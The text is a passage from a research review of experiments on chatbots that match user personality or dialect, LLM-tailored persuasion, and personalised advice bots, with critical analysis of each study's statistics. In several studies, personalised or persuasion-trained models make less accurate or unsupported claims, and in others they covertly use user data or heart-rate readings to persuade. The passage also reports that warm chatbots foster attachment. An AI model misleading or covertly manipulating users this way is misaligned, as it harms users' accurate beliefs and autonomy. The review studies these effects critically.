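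The personality test is another weakness. Fernau and colleagues used twelve questions in the style of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types by dividing them in two on each of four scales. Critics have attacked the indicator's validity since at least the 1990s, and unlike the Big Five it does not treat traits as matters of degree. The twelve questions covered extraversion and a scale from "thinking" to "feeling". Scores on each scale ranged from 6 to 30, with the dividing line at 18, so someone who scored 19 for extraversion was grouped with someone who scored 30 rather than someone who scored 17. Participants did not find the "feeling" chatbots significantly more emotional than the "thinking" ones, so the experiment mainly tested extraversion.

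### Evidence for a crossover, and a study of repeated use

In *Birds of a feather flock together*, Jin and Eastin (2022) studied 291 people and two versions of a chatbot that recommended products, one extraverted and one introverted. Highly extraverted users were more satisfied with the extraverted version and found it friendlier, and users low in extraversion responded the same way to the introverted version. Jin and Eastin identified the range of extraversion scores over which users' responses to the two chatbots differed significantly, rather than dividing users into types.

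These experiments don't explain why extraversion produced a crossover when people shopped but not when they looked for a job. One possibility is that job seekers expect formality from any adviser, while shoppers are freer to follow their own taste. In the shopping experiment, greater satisfaction and perceived friendliness also went with more favourable attitudes to the product, which would interest the shop more than the shopper. Nass and Lee's book reviews showed the same pattern.

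Most of this evidence comes from studies with a single short session. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022), however, 34 people used three chatbots on their own phones for four days each. One chatbot was extraverted, one average and one introverted, and the participants included people with low, average and high extraversion. The chatbots asked about stressful events and sent a report on the fourth day.

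Most participants preferred the extraverted chatbot, but a general preference for one agent doesn't support matching. They also wrote significantly more words to the introverted one, so the chatbot people like less might be better for getting them to describe their stress in detail. Völkel and colleagues had trouble making the introverted chatbot seem introverted. The chatbots also differed in more than personality, since all three provided charts but only the extraverted one added a picture of a smiley to sum up the user's mood. The sample of 34 people, spread over three levels of extraversion, is too small to rule out a moderate crossover.

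Rahman and Desai review several other experiments, with equally mixed results. One team matched a health assistant's Big Five profile to the user's and found no significant benefit. Another matched an advice chatbot to the user on three traits and found significant effects mainly for extraversion. A third varied how agreeable a chatbot was. Agreeable users especially liked the agreeable version, but most users disliked the disagreeable one, whatever their own personality. Users' own agreeableness changed how strongly they preferred the agreeable version but didn't reverse the preference, so an operator could give everyone that version.

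### Sales data

*Making conversations with chatbots more personalized* (Shumanov and Johnson, 2021) analyzed over 57,000 chatbot interactions with consumers, far more data than any of these experiments had. Shumanov and Johnson used machine learning to predict consumers' personality during the interactions and gave the chatbot a personality through the language of its responses. Rahman and Desai identify the matched trait as extraversion. Matching increased engagement and purchases in interactions "involving social gain".

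With so many interactions, chance is an unlikely explanation, but that does not show that matching caused the purchases. To test that, researchers would have to randomly vary the chatbot's personality among consumers of the same personality, and Shumanov and Johnson's abstract does not mention random assignment. If the chatbot usually spoke in an extraverted style, for example, most matched consumers would be extraverts, who might chat longer and buy more whatever the chatbot's style. Inferring personality from the conversation can create a similar problem. If a program treats long messages as a sign of extraversion, and the operator treats long conversations as a sign of engagement, talkative consumers will score highly on both.

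Shumanov and Johnson limit their result to "social gain" and add that matching is most beneficial for socially important interactions, so the result does not support matching for every kind of product. It also measures what the seller gained, not whether consumers were better off.

### Matching with language models

The chatbots in the earlier experiments followed scripts or rules. A language model can take on a personality from a few lines in its prompt and keep it up in a free conversation, so researchers can vary all five traits at once. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai had 150 American adults plan a day in New York City with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompt set all five traits to low, medium or high, and 50 people used each version.

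The medium agent did best, scoring significantly higher than the low agent on all six measures (intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and intention to use it), and higher than the high agent on intelligence and likeability. Median likeability out of 5 was 4.0 for the low agent, 4.8 for the medium one and 4.3 for the high one. One participant called the high agent "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader. Besides toning the agent down, the low setting made it less agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable, so its poor ratings are weak evidence of how people feel about an agent that is merely reserved.

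Rahman and Desai did not choose an agent to suit each participant. They assigned the agents without regard to personality and calculated afterwards how similar each pair happened to be:

alignment = 1 − d / √80.

Here d is the straight-line distance between the person's and the agent's scores on five traits, each scored from 1 to 5. The largest possible distance is √80, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. Alignment correlated with all six measures, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for human-likeness to 0.30 for likeability.

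Much of the correlation between alignment and liking may have nothing to do with similarity. Someone with the average scores of Rahman and Desai's participants has an alignment of 0.34 with the low agent, 0.80 with the medium agent and 0.62 with the high agent. The medium agent was the best liked and the closest to most people, so anything that made it popular would produce such a correlation. When Rahman and Desai controlled for which agent people had used, alignment significantly improved the prediction of only one of the five measures they report, trust. It explained a further 2.5% of the variation in trust, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If alignment had no effect and the five tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 23% of the time.

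The study supports a moderate personality for everyone much more strongly than it supports matching. No version of the agent combined low extraversion with high agreeableness or conscientiousness, so the study also doesn't show whether a different agent would suit some users better, such as very introverted ones.

A language model may also match its user without being told to. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) simulated 1,000 conversations with each of seven models, which played helpers such as customer service staff. Another model played a user with a strong personality, such as chronic cynicism or excessive enthusiasm. Both models answered a Big Five questionnaire before and after talking. The more agreeable the user, the more the helper's answers shifted towards agreeableness, with an average correlation of 0.38. The correlation was 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31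 for extraversion, and larger models generally shifted more.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it will behave with people, and the prompt in the second round included the whole conversation. But if models do drift in this way, an experiment that compares a matched agent with an unadapted one may be comparing deliberate matching with accidental matching.

### Adapting to a label or to behaviour

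An agent could adapt to a trait label ("this user is disagreeable") or to what the user does, such as hesitating or asking for details. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) compared these approaches in 9,000 simulated conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. Language models played both the agents and the users, and each simulated user expressed one end of one Big Five trait. Two other language models judged the conversations, so "satisfaction" here means their opinion of which agent a user would have found more satisfying.

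Some agents received no information about personality, some received the user's correct trait label, and some were told to adapt to the personality the user revealed in the conversation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the adapted agent won, followed by the percentage that the unadapted agent won. The rest were ties.

| Simulated user | Adapting to the label | Adapting to visible behaviour |
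|---|---|---|
| Open | 82–17 | 59–39 |
| Extraverted | 73–26 | 60–36 |
| Neurotic | 64–35 | 68–31 |
| Introverted | 38–55 | 62–30 |
| Disagreeable | 32–68 | 55–44 |
| Average of all ten types | 57–39 | 60–35 |

Adapting to behaviour beat no adaptation for all ten types of user. Adapting to the label did better still for open and extraverted users, but worse than no adaptation for introverted, disagreeable and closed users. The failure with disagreeable users came mainly from two of the three models, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answered hostility with hostility, as literal matching would require. GPT-4o did not show this pattern.

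The simulation favored labels because every label was correct. In ordinary use, an agent would have to infer them, and it would often be wrong if it were only as accurate as the plain assistant that Peters and colleagues tested. The results for introverted users, however, may be weak evidence about real introverts, because the simulated users hardly showed the trait that the agent was adapting to. When judges picked the three most evident of ten traits in each conversation, they picked introversion for only 28% of the users who were supposed to have it, while random choice would give 30%.

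Both kinds of adaptation made the agents less truthful. Their average truthfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.71 without adaptation to 4.61 with adaptation to behaviour and 4.54 with labels. It fell most with the users whom labels seemed to please most, from 4.52 to 3.93 with extraverted users and from 4.56 to 3.95 with open users. The judges marked an agent down for specific claims that neither the database nor the conversation supported. For example, an agent that knows only a restaurant's cuisine and price might promise an adventurous diner a daring menu, which would make the conversation more enjoyable but might lead to a disappointing meal.

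Agents that adapted to the user's behaviour met the user's requirements slightly better than unadapted agents (4.53 against 4.41) and gave the requested information more reliably (4.72 against 4.64). The gains from adapting to labels were not significant. An operator who looked only at these scores and at satisfaction would miss the loss of truthfulness.

To check the model judges, Shoaeinaeini and colleagues showed each of 175 pairs of conversations to two human raters. The raters agreed with the model judges 59% of the time and with each other 47% of the time. Without ties, the figures rose to 76% and 65%. The model judges therefore seem to reflect onlookers' opinions when onlookers agree. But the human raters, like the model judges, were guessing what would satisfy someone else, and the simulated users had no real bookings to be satisfied or dissatisfied with.

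### Speaking the user's dialect

When an agent imitates a group's way of speaking, the listener may hear it as mockery, a risk that mostly doesn't arise when it imitates extraversion. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Queer slang is closer to standard English and consists of words and phrases LGBTQ+ people use.

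Basoah and colleagues showed participants two short videos full of easily missed details, then asked difficult questions about them, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An assistant suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety of English for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and the researchers counted acceptances as reliance. GPT-4 had translated the suggestions in advance, and the researchers kept only phrases that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the right variety.

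The table shows which assistant did better on each measure and by how many standard deviations.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Standard English, 0.12 | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard English, 0.19 | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard English, 0.20 | No significant difference |
| Lower frustration | Standard English, 0.21 | Standard English, 0.25 |
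| Feeling of social presence | No significant difference | Queer slang, 0.23 |
| Overall preference | Standard English, 0.44 | No significant difference |

Speakers of African American English thus preferred the assistant that did *not* use their variety, and trusted and relied on it more. Most of the differences are small, but all are in the same direction. The paper's abstract suggests that queer slang speakers also relied more on the assistant that used standard English, but that difference was only 0.08 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.09. These comparisons include only participants who noticed that the assistant was using their variety, which leaves out about a fifth of each group.

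Participants' comments help explain the averages. Some African American English speakers said the assistant sounded like them or was more fun. Others thought it was stereotyping or making fun of Black people, and one disliked the idea particularly if the programmer wasn't Black. A few called the dialect improper English, so part of the preference for standard English may come from the dialect's low status in American society, and would then remain even if the imitation were perfect. Many also found the standard assistant easier to understand or more professional, which are reasonable things to want from a machine that answers factual questions.

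Speakers of queer slang were divided. One enjoyed "being called diva", while another said that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly. Their average preference was almost exactly zero (0.009 standard deviations), but some were delighted and others felt mocked. Group membership alone doesn't predict which reaction a user will have, which is a reason to let users set the agent's manner.

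The experiment was also a demanding test of imitation, because the participants never wrote to the assistant. It used the group's variety from its first suggestion and continued regardless of how they reacted. Screening gave the researchers good evidence that the participants knew and used the variety, but it could not show whether someone who speaks African American English at home wants to hear it from a computer.

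## Experiments on persuasion tailored to the listener

Persuasion offers the largest controlled tests of tailoring because the experiments are easy to run at scale. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, show some of them a tailored message and others an untailored one, and then ask again. This can take just ten minutes. A language model can write each message for almost nothing, and online panels supply thousands of participants. Experiments on tailored teaching take longer because pupils need time to learn.

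These experiments measure how far the persuader shifts participants' opinions. In the largest, the researchers told the model which position to argue on one of 707 political issues, and balanced the issues between left and right. A larger effect therefore doesn't show that participants ended up with better opinions.

### Matched and mismatched messages

Psychologists were studying tailored messages long before language models could write them. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer, Madzelan and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experimental tests of motivational matching, which means designing a message around the reader's motives. One version of a leaflet on exercise might promise more energy to people who focus on what they could gain, while another might warn of heart disease to people who focus on what could go wrong. Matching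 generally makes messages more persuasive, but the size of the benefit depends on what researchers compare the matched messages with.

Many experiments compare a message that fits the reader with one that fits the opposite kind of reader. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance*, point out that this comparison combines the benefit of a good fit with the harm of a bad one. In their own experiments with American adults, appealing to the wrong political values, such as conservative values for a liberal reader, did more harm than appealing to the right ones did good.

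Suppose a generic message shifts opinion by 6 points, a message matched to the reader's traits also shifts it by 6, and a mismatched one shifts it by 4. An experimenter who compares matched with mismatched messages will report a 2-point advantage for matching. But a campaign that replaces its generic message with tailored ones will gain nothing when it guesses a reader's traits correctly and lose 2 points when it guesses wrong.

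### Advertisements tailored to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people, in which tailoring generally worked. In the first, an early GPT model wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated on an 11-point scale which of the two was more effective. For each additional standard deviation in extraversion, participants' ratings were 0.40 standard deviations more favourable to the extravert's advertisement. The equivalent effects were 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while agreeableness had no significant effect. In a repeat with 471 people, the effects of extraversion, openness and conscientiousness were smaller (0.29, 0.16 and 0.20) but still significant.

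These slopes do not establish a crossover, because they could be the same if everyone preferred the advertisement aimed at extraverts and extraverts preferred it more strongly.

Only the last experiment included generic advertisements. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each of them advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers, tailored to whichever of three traits was most extreme in that person. Among people seeing their first advertisement for Rome, those who saw a tailored one rated it 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than those who saw a generic one, and were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. When the same people rated both kinds, the differences were 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, none of the differences was significant.

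The generic advertisements may have been a weak comparison. For these, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to write a short advertisement for the product. The generic Rome advertisement they print is shorter than the three tailored ones printed with it and ends in a string of hashtags. Describing the reader may have led ChatGPT to write more vividly, which could have appealed to people with any personality. To check this, the researchers would have had to show some people an advertisement tailored to someone else.

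### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short debates with either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

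In the best-known result, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human without it. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) But this comparison changes two things at once, by replacing a human with GPT-4 and adding the information.

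GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, a difference that was not significant. The effect of the information alone is therefore

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487,

or odds 48.7% higher. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. They had made a calculation error, and their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. The experiment had only 150 debates of each kind, too few to tell whether tailoring did nothing or more than doubled the odds. Human opponents who received the same information were no more persuasive than those who did not.

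### Political messages with a strong generic alternative

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested tailored messages in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 received up to nine facts about a participant, such as age, occupation and party, and wrote an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. It was instructed to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the person without revealing that it knew anything about them. Other participants read a generic argument, a message tailored to incorrect information about them, or nothing.

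The generic message shifted opinion by an average of 6.20 percentage points compared with reading nothing, the correctly tailored message by 4.83, and the wrongly tailored message by 3.12. Only the difference between the generic and wrongly tailored messages was significant. Using nine facts worked no better than using one. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, correctly tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones.

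The average result is consistent with a small benefit from tailoring. The p-value of 0.226 for the difference between correctly tailored and generic messages implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points. Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their experiment does not prove tailoring ineffective in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), their response to a letter by two of the researchers behind the iPhone advertisements. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

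A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), has since produced a more precise estimate. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Others were also trained on data that included nine further facts, such as age and party. The study compared these models with models that had no such information. The table compares the average effect of personalisation with the effects of other changes.

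| Change | Compared with | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | No such information | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | Telling it only to be as persuasive as it can | 2.29 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | The same models without it | 2.32 |
| Training for persuasion, developers' finished models | The same models without it | 0.63 |
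| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o | Its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personalisation had a real but small benefit, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points, and no method of personalisation added more than a point. This interval falls within the wide interval from the 2024 experiment, so the two results do not conflict. Training for persuasion helped open models far more than personalisation did. It had only a slight advantage over personalisation on models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already trained extensively.

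A model without prior information could still learn about its user, because the conversations lasted seven turns on average and people could explain their views. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing those views *in advance*. Replying to the user's objections may have a larger effect, and both versions of the model could do that.

The more effective techniques also gave listeners less accurate information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions.

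### Appeals written for someone else

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, compared correctly tailored messages with generic and wrongly tailored ones. They recruited 658 Americans for one experiment and 642 for another. Each participant saw six short posts on a single page, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves, and the researchers passed on the donations.

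Caffier and colleagues defined 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six posts, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set of three, one post was generic, one addressed the participant's own group, and one addressed the opposite group. An older, right-leaning, religious man, for example, would also see posts meant for young, left-leaning, non-religious women. This is a severe test, because an operator who guesses wrong about someone will seldom get all four traits wrong.

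In the first experiment, 16 people with academic training in behavioural science wrote the human appeals. Tailored appeals did not attract significantly more money than generic ones, but they did attract more than wrongly tailored ones, by 3.8 percentage points of what donors gave away. But when Caffier and colleagues analysed human and model appeals separately, none of the differences in donations was significant.

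In the second experiment, the researchers tried to give the human writers a better chance. They recruited 164 ordinary Americans, asked them to write for people like themselves, and offered a $10 prize for each of the ten most successful posts. This time, correctly tailored appeals raised significantly more than both alternatives. The table shows the average donation to each kind of appeal, as a percentage of the bonus, and participants' reactions.

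| Second experiment | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation, all appeals | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of model appeals (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human appeals (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| Approval of model appeals (−1 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Approval of human appeals (−1 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better the second time because the writers belonged to the groups they were writing for. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments. In the second experiment, the gain over generic appeals was closer to significance for the model's posts (p = 0.059) than for the human ones (p = 0.151), and it became significant only when the researchers combined the two sets. The change between experiments may be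 due more to chance than to the writers. The sums are also very small, since 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus is about a quarter of a cent.

In both experiments, participants found the model's appeals significantly less persuasive when tailored to the opposite group. The drop was not significant for human-written appeals, perhaps because people tailored theirs less heavily. Yet in the second experiment, wrongly tailored appeals raised almost exactly as much money as generic ones.

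The same experiment could therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether tailoring is judged by donations or by how persuasive people found the model's appeals. For donations, correct tailoring gains 2.6 percentage points and wrong tailoring loses 0.1, so the accuracy threshold from the theory section is about 4%, and a fundraiser should tailor on almost any guess. That loss is uncertain, however, and a loss of 2 points would also fit the data and raise the threshold to over 40%. For persuasiveness, correct tailoring gains nothing and wrong tailoring loses 0.39 points, so no level of accuracy would justify it.

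### Why the results differ

The quality of the generic message probably explains part of the disagreement. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with strong generic ones, since the instructions for both told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should select its arguments strategically. The study of the Rome advertisement used a weaker generic message. But Caffier and colleagues gave the same instructions for generic and tailored appeals, apart from the lines about the audience, and still found a gain from tailoring in one of their two experiments.

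Language models may also be better at general persuasion than at tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people preferred the model's advertisement to a human one 51.1% of the time, nearly a tie, when both targeted a particular personality. In a separate experiment, the advertisements used general principles such as authority and scarcity, and people preferred the model's 59.1% of the time. But the second experiment used pictures as well as text, so the difference may have more to do with the images than with tailoring.

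Another possible explanation is that personality is a better basis for tailoring than demographic facts. Matz and colleagues mostly used personality and moral values, while Hackenburg and Margetts used facts such as age and party. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that tailoring to personality helps in politics too. In its first two experiments, 440 and 804 people rated real British political advertisements, and they tended to find an advertisement more persuasive the more closely its appeal matched their openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage for political advertisements that targeted personality.

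Demographic tailoring could fail because the model writes for a stereotype. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may reduce the varied opinions of a group such as Democrats to a single typical one, and so write messages that put off the Democrats who do not hold it. Personality labels could cause the same problem. To target people low in conscientiousness, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to advertise sneakers to someone "disorganized and careless". When they gave it several traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each trait rather than an advertisement for one person.

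The effect in the 2025 study was probably small because the best arguments on a political issue are much the same for most people. Poor information about individuals cannot explain it, since the model had each participant's own opinion and the reasons for it, which are more relevant to a political argument than age or extraversion. A weekend in Rome gives a writer more to choose from, because the nightlife, the ruins and the chance to do nothing appeal to different travellers. Matz and colleagues give a similar explanation for why tailoring helped sell the trip but not the sneakers. No experiment has yet compared messages tailored to personality, messages tailored to demographic facts and a good generic message on the same topic.

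The studies also measure different things, and people's ratings of a message are an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that asking people how persuasive a message is may overstate how much it persuades them. In one of the experiments by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw a single iPhone advertisement and a single political speech. A good match between message and person raised ratings of both, but had no significant effect on what people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. In the charity experiment, by contrast, correct tailoring raised donations in the second round but did not raise ratings of the model's appeals.

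For political conversation, the best estimate is that knowing about the user in advance adds less than one percentage point to an agent's persuasive effect. Tailoring may help more in advertising holidays and other products that people value for different reasons, but the evidence that it works better than a generic advertisement for these products comes mainly from one experiment with 297 people.

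### How an agent learns which appeal to use

A conversational agent can adapt to the listener at every turn, which a fixed message cannot do. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program to choose each reply. They started with 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o and a record of how far each participant's opinion had moved. They used this data to train another version of GPT-4o, called a reward model, to predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This method accounts for the 2.32-point gain in the open models. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain.

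In the personalised version, the reward model also read the user's profile. Write S(a, h, u) for the predicted effect of reply a, after conversation h, on user u. The profile might affect the prediction only by adding or subtracting the same amount for every reply:

S(a, h, u) = f(a, h) + g(u).

The user's profile affects which reply the program chooses only if the best reply differs between users, as when a personal story works best on one and a statistic on another. Otherwise the same reply ranks first for every user, even if the program correctly predicts that older people are harder to persuade.

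Learning which styles of argument persuade which groups takes a lot of data, because each conversation shows only how one person responded to the replies they received, not how they would have responded to others. Suppose an operator wanted to compare eight styles of argument in each of the 24 groups that Caffier and colleagues used. The 56,283 conversations would provide about 293 for each combination of style and group. If changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison of two styles within one group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A difference of 4.6 points is more than ten times the average benefit of personalisation in the 2025 study.

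A program can learn more about a user by pooling data from similar users, for example by treating a reply's success with other retired churchgoers as evidence of how a retired churchgoer will respond. But then it is relying on a group average again. A program that keeps learning while in use can also entrench its mistakes, because once it stops telling stories to a group, it gets no more evidence on how members of that group respond to them.

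The reward model was also trained to predict only changes of opinion, regardless of whether the statements were true. Using it to choose replies lowered the proportion of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the open models. An operator who wanted an agent to help its users would have to reward something else, such as whether users still agreed with their decisions a month later.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

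In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. Heart rate is harder to hide from a headset than age or political party, which people can decline to state. These signals reflect passing states rather than traits, but using them to persuade someone is an extreme form of implicit personalisation.

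In two of the four conversations, the model received the measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the measurements. Participants did not know about this during the first two conversations, only one of which used the measurements. They rated the adaptive version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (3.75 against 2.33). Across all four conversations, adaptation was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with adaptation and 12 of 46 without it.

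These effects are large for such a small change to the prompt, but they come from 24 people. The experiment also cannot show that the measurements caused them, because Wei and colleagues switched the measurements and the instructions to adapt on and off together. They did separate the two in a preliminary test. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 assessments when the model had both, 38 when it had only the instructions, and 7 when it had only the measurements. The model therefore rarely adapted visibly without some measurements, but those measurements may not have given it accurate information about the person.

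The adaptive version also asked questions less often. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary version, and its conversations were slightly shorter. A chatbot that made more assertions might have been just as persuasive without measuring the user's pulse. Wei and colleagues could test this by giving the model the same instructions but another participant's readings, much as Caffier and colleagues showed people appeals written for someone else.

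## Trials of lasting outcomes: advice, learning and health

Most experiments on matching and persuasion end within an hour, so they measure people's immediate reactions to a conversation. Benefits such as better relationships, better exam results and less smoking take longer to appear. Trials that bring people back over days or weeks come closer to measuring these benefits, though many still rely on self-reports.

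### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had an assigned topic, such as how to set boundaries with someone who drains your energy. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

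The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first kept no information from one day to the next, and the second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their background, hobbies, life events and psychology. For example, a high score for enjoying difficult thinking became "likes mental challenges".

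The table compares each personalised chatbot with the first one. The figures are values of d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot personalised its answers | 0.67 | 0.79 | Check that the design worked |
| Closeness, first session | −0.07 | 0.15 | Planned |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | 0.05 | 0.07 | Planned |
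| Regret about sharing information or decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 | Planned |
| Competence, first session | −0.04 | 0.01 | Exploratory |
| Willingness to take advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 | Exploratory |

People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or think it more competent. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose at similar rates in all three groups over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. But the topic changed every day and every group used a chatbot, so some of the rise may have other causes.

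Bad guesses about users cannot explain the lack of benefit, because people had described themselves in the questionnaire and the chatbots were told to use this information without speculating about anything else. The trial therefore tested adaptation to what people said about themselves, and does not show what happens when a chatbot infers traits from someone's name or writing style, which would probably give it worse information.

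Akbulut and colleagues registered five questions in advance, about closeness, over-reliance, self-disclosure, comfort with seeking advice, and regret. They corrected those results for the number of tests, but not the exploratory results, which include competence, usefulness and willingness to take advice. After correction, only one planned comparison between a personalised chatbot and the ordinary one was significant. People whose chatbot had a survey profile ended the study relatively more comfortable about asking human experts for advice, but this result comes from a different statistical model than the researchers had planned to use.

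### Why people resisted advice on the first day

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know users before they have got acquainted. This could explain the result for the chatbot with the survey profile, but memory cannot have caused the result for the other, which had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day.

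In the first session, both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to personalise, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. The memory group's chatbot had no information about the user yet, so its first session shows roughly what the instructions do on their own. They lowered willingness to take advice by 0.34 points, compared with 0.39 points when the chatbot also had a profile. On these figures, the profile itself made almost no difference. The figures are approximate because Akbulut and colleagues estimated them by fitting a line through all five sessions.

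The gap then narrowed. Willingness rose by an extra 0.05 points per session in the survey group, enough to halve the gap by the fifth day, and by an extra 0.02 points in the memory group, which was not significant. Neither group's trend line overtakes that of the ordinary chatbot within the five days.

Lower willingness is not necessarily bad, since the trial did not measure whether the advice was good or whether anyone's relationships improved. Personalisation did not make people more gullible in the one task that tested this, which offered them possible and impossible uses for a household object, though the memory group accepted more of the *plausible* suggestions (d = 0.17). Over the week, personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.25 a session in the memory group and 0.16 with the ordinary chatbot, although people did not report that their conversations were more intimate.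 Both results are exploratory. If the disclosure result holds up, memory gives the operator a fuller user model without users realising how much they have added to it.

### A month with a chatbot that remembers

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with similar results for memory. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Only some of the chatbots had access to earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. But they found the chatbot no more engaging, likeable or helpful with access, and access had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by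 3 points out of 100) and AI seem more conscious (by 4.5 points).

The trial also varied how friendly the chatbot was. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, and added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. On the first day, users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, partly because users liked the cold versions more than they had at first.

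Users of the warm versions nevertheless became more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points, and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was no better after the month. The estimated difference was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny benefit.

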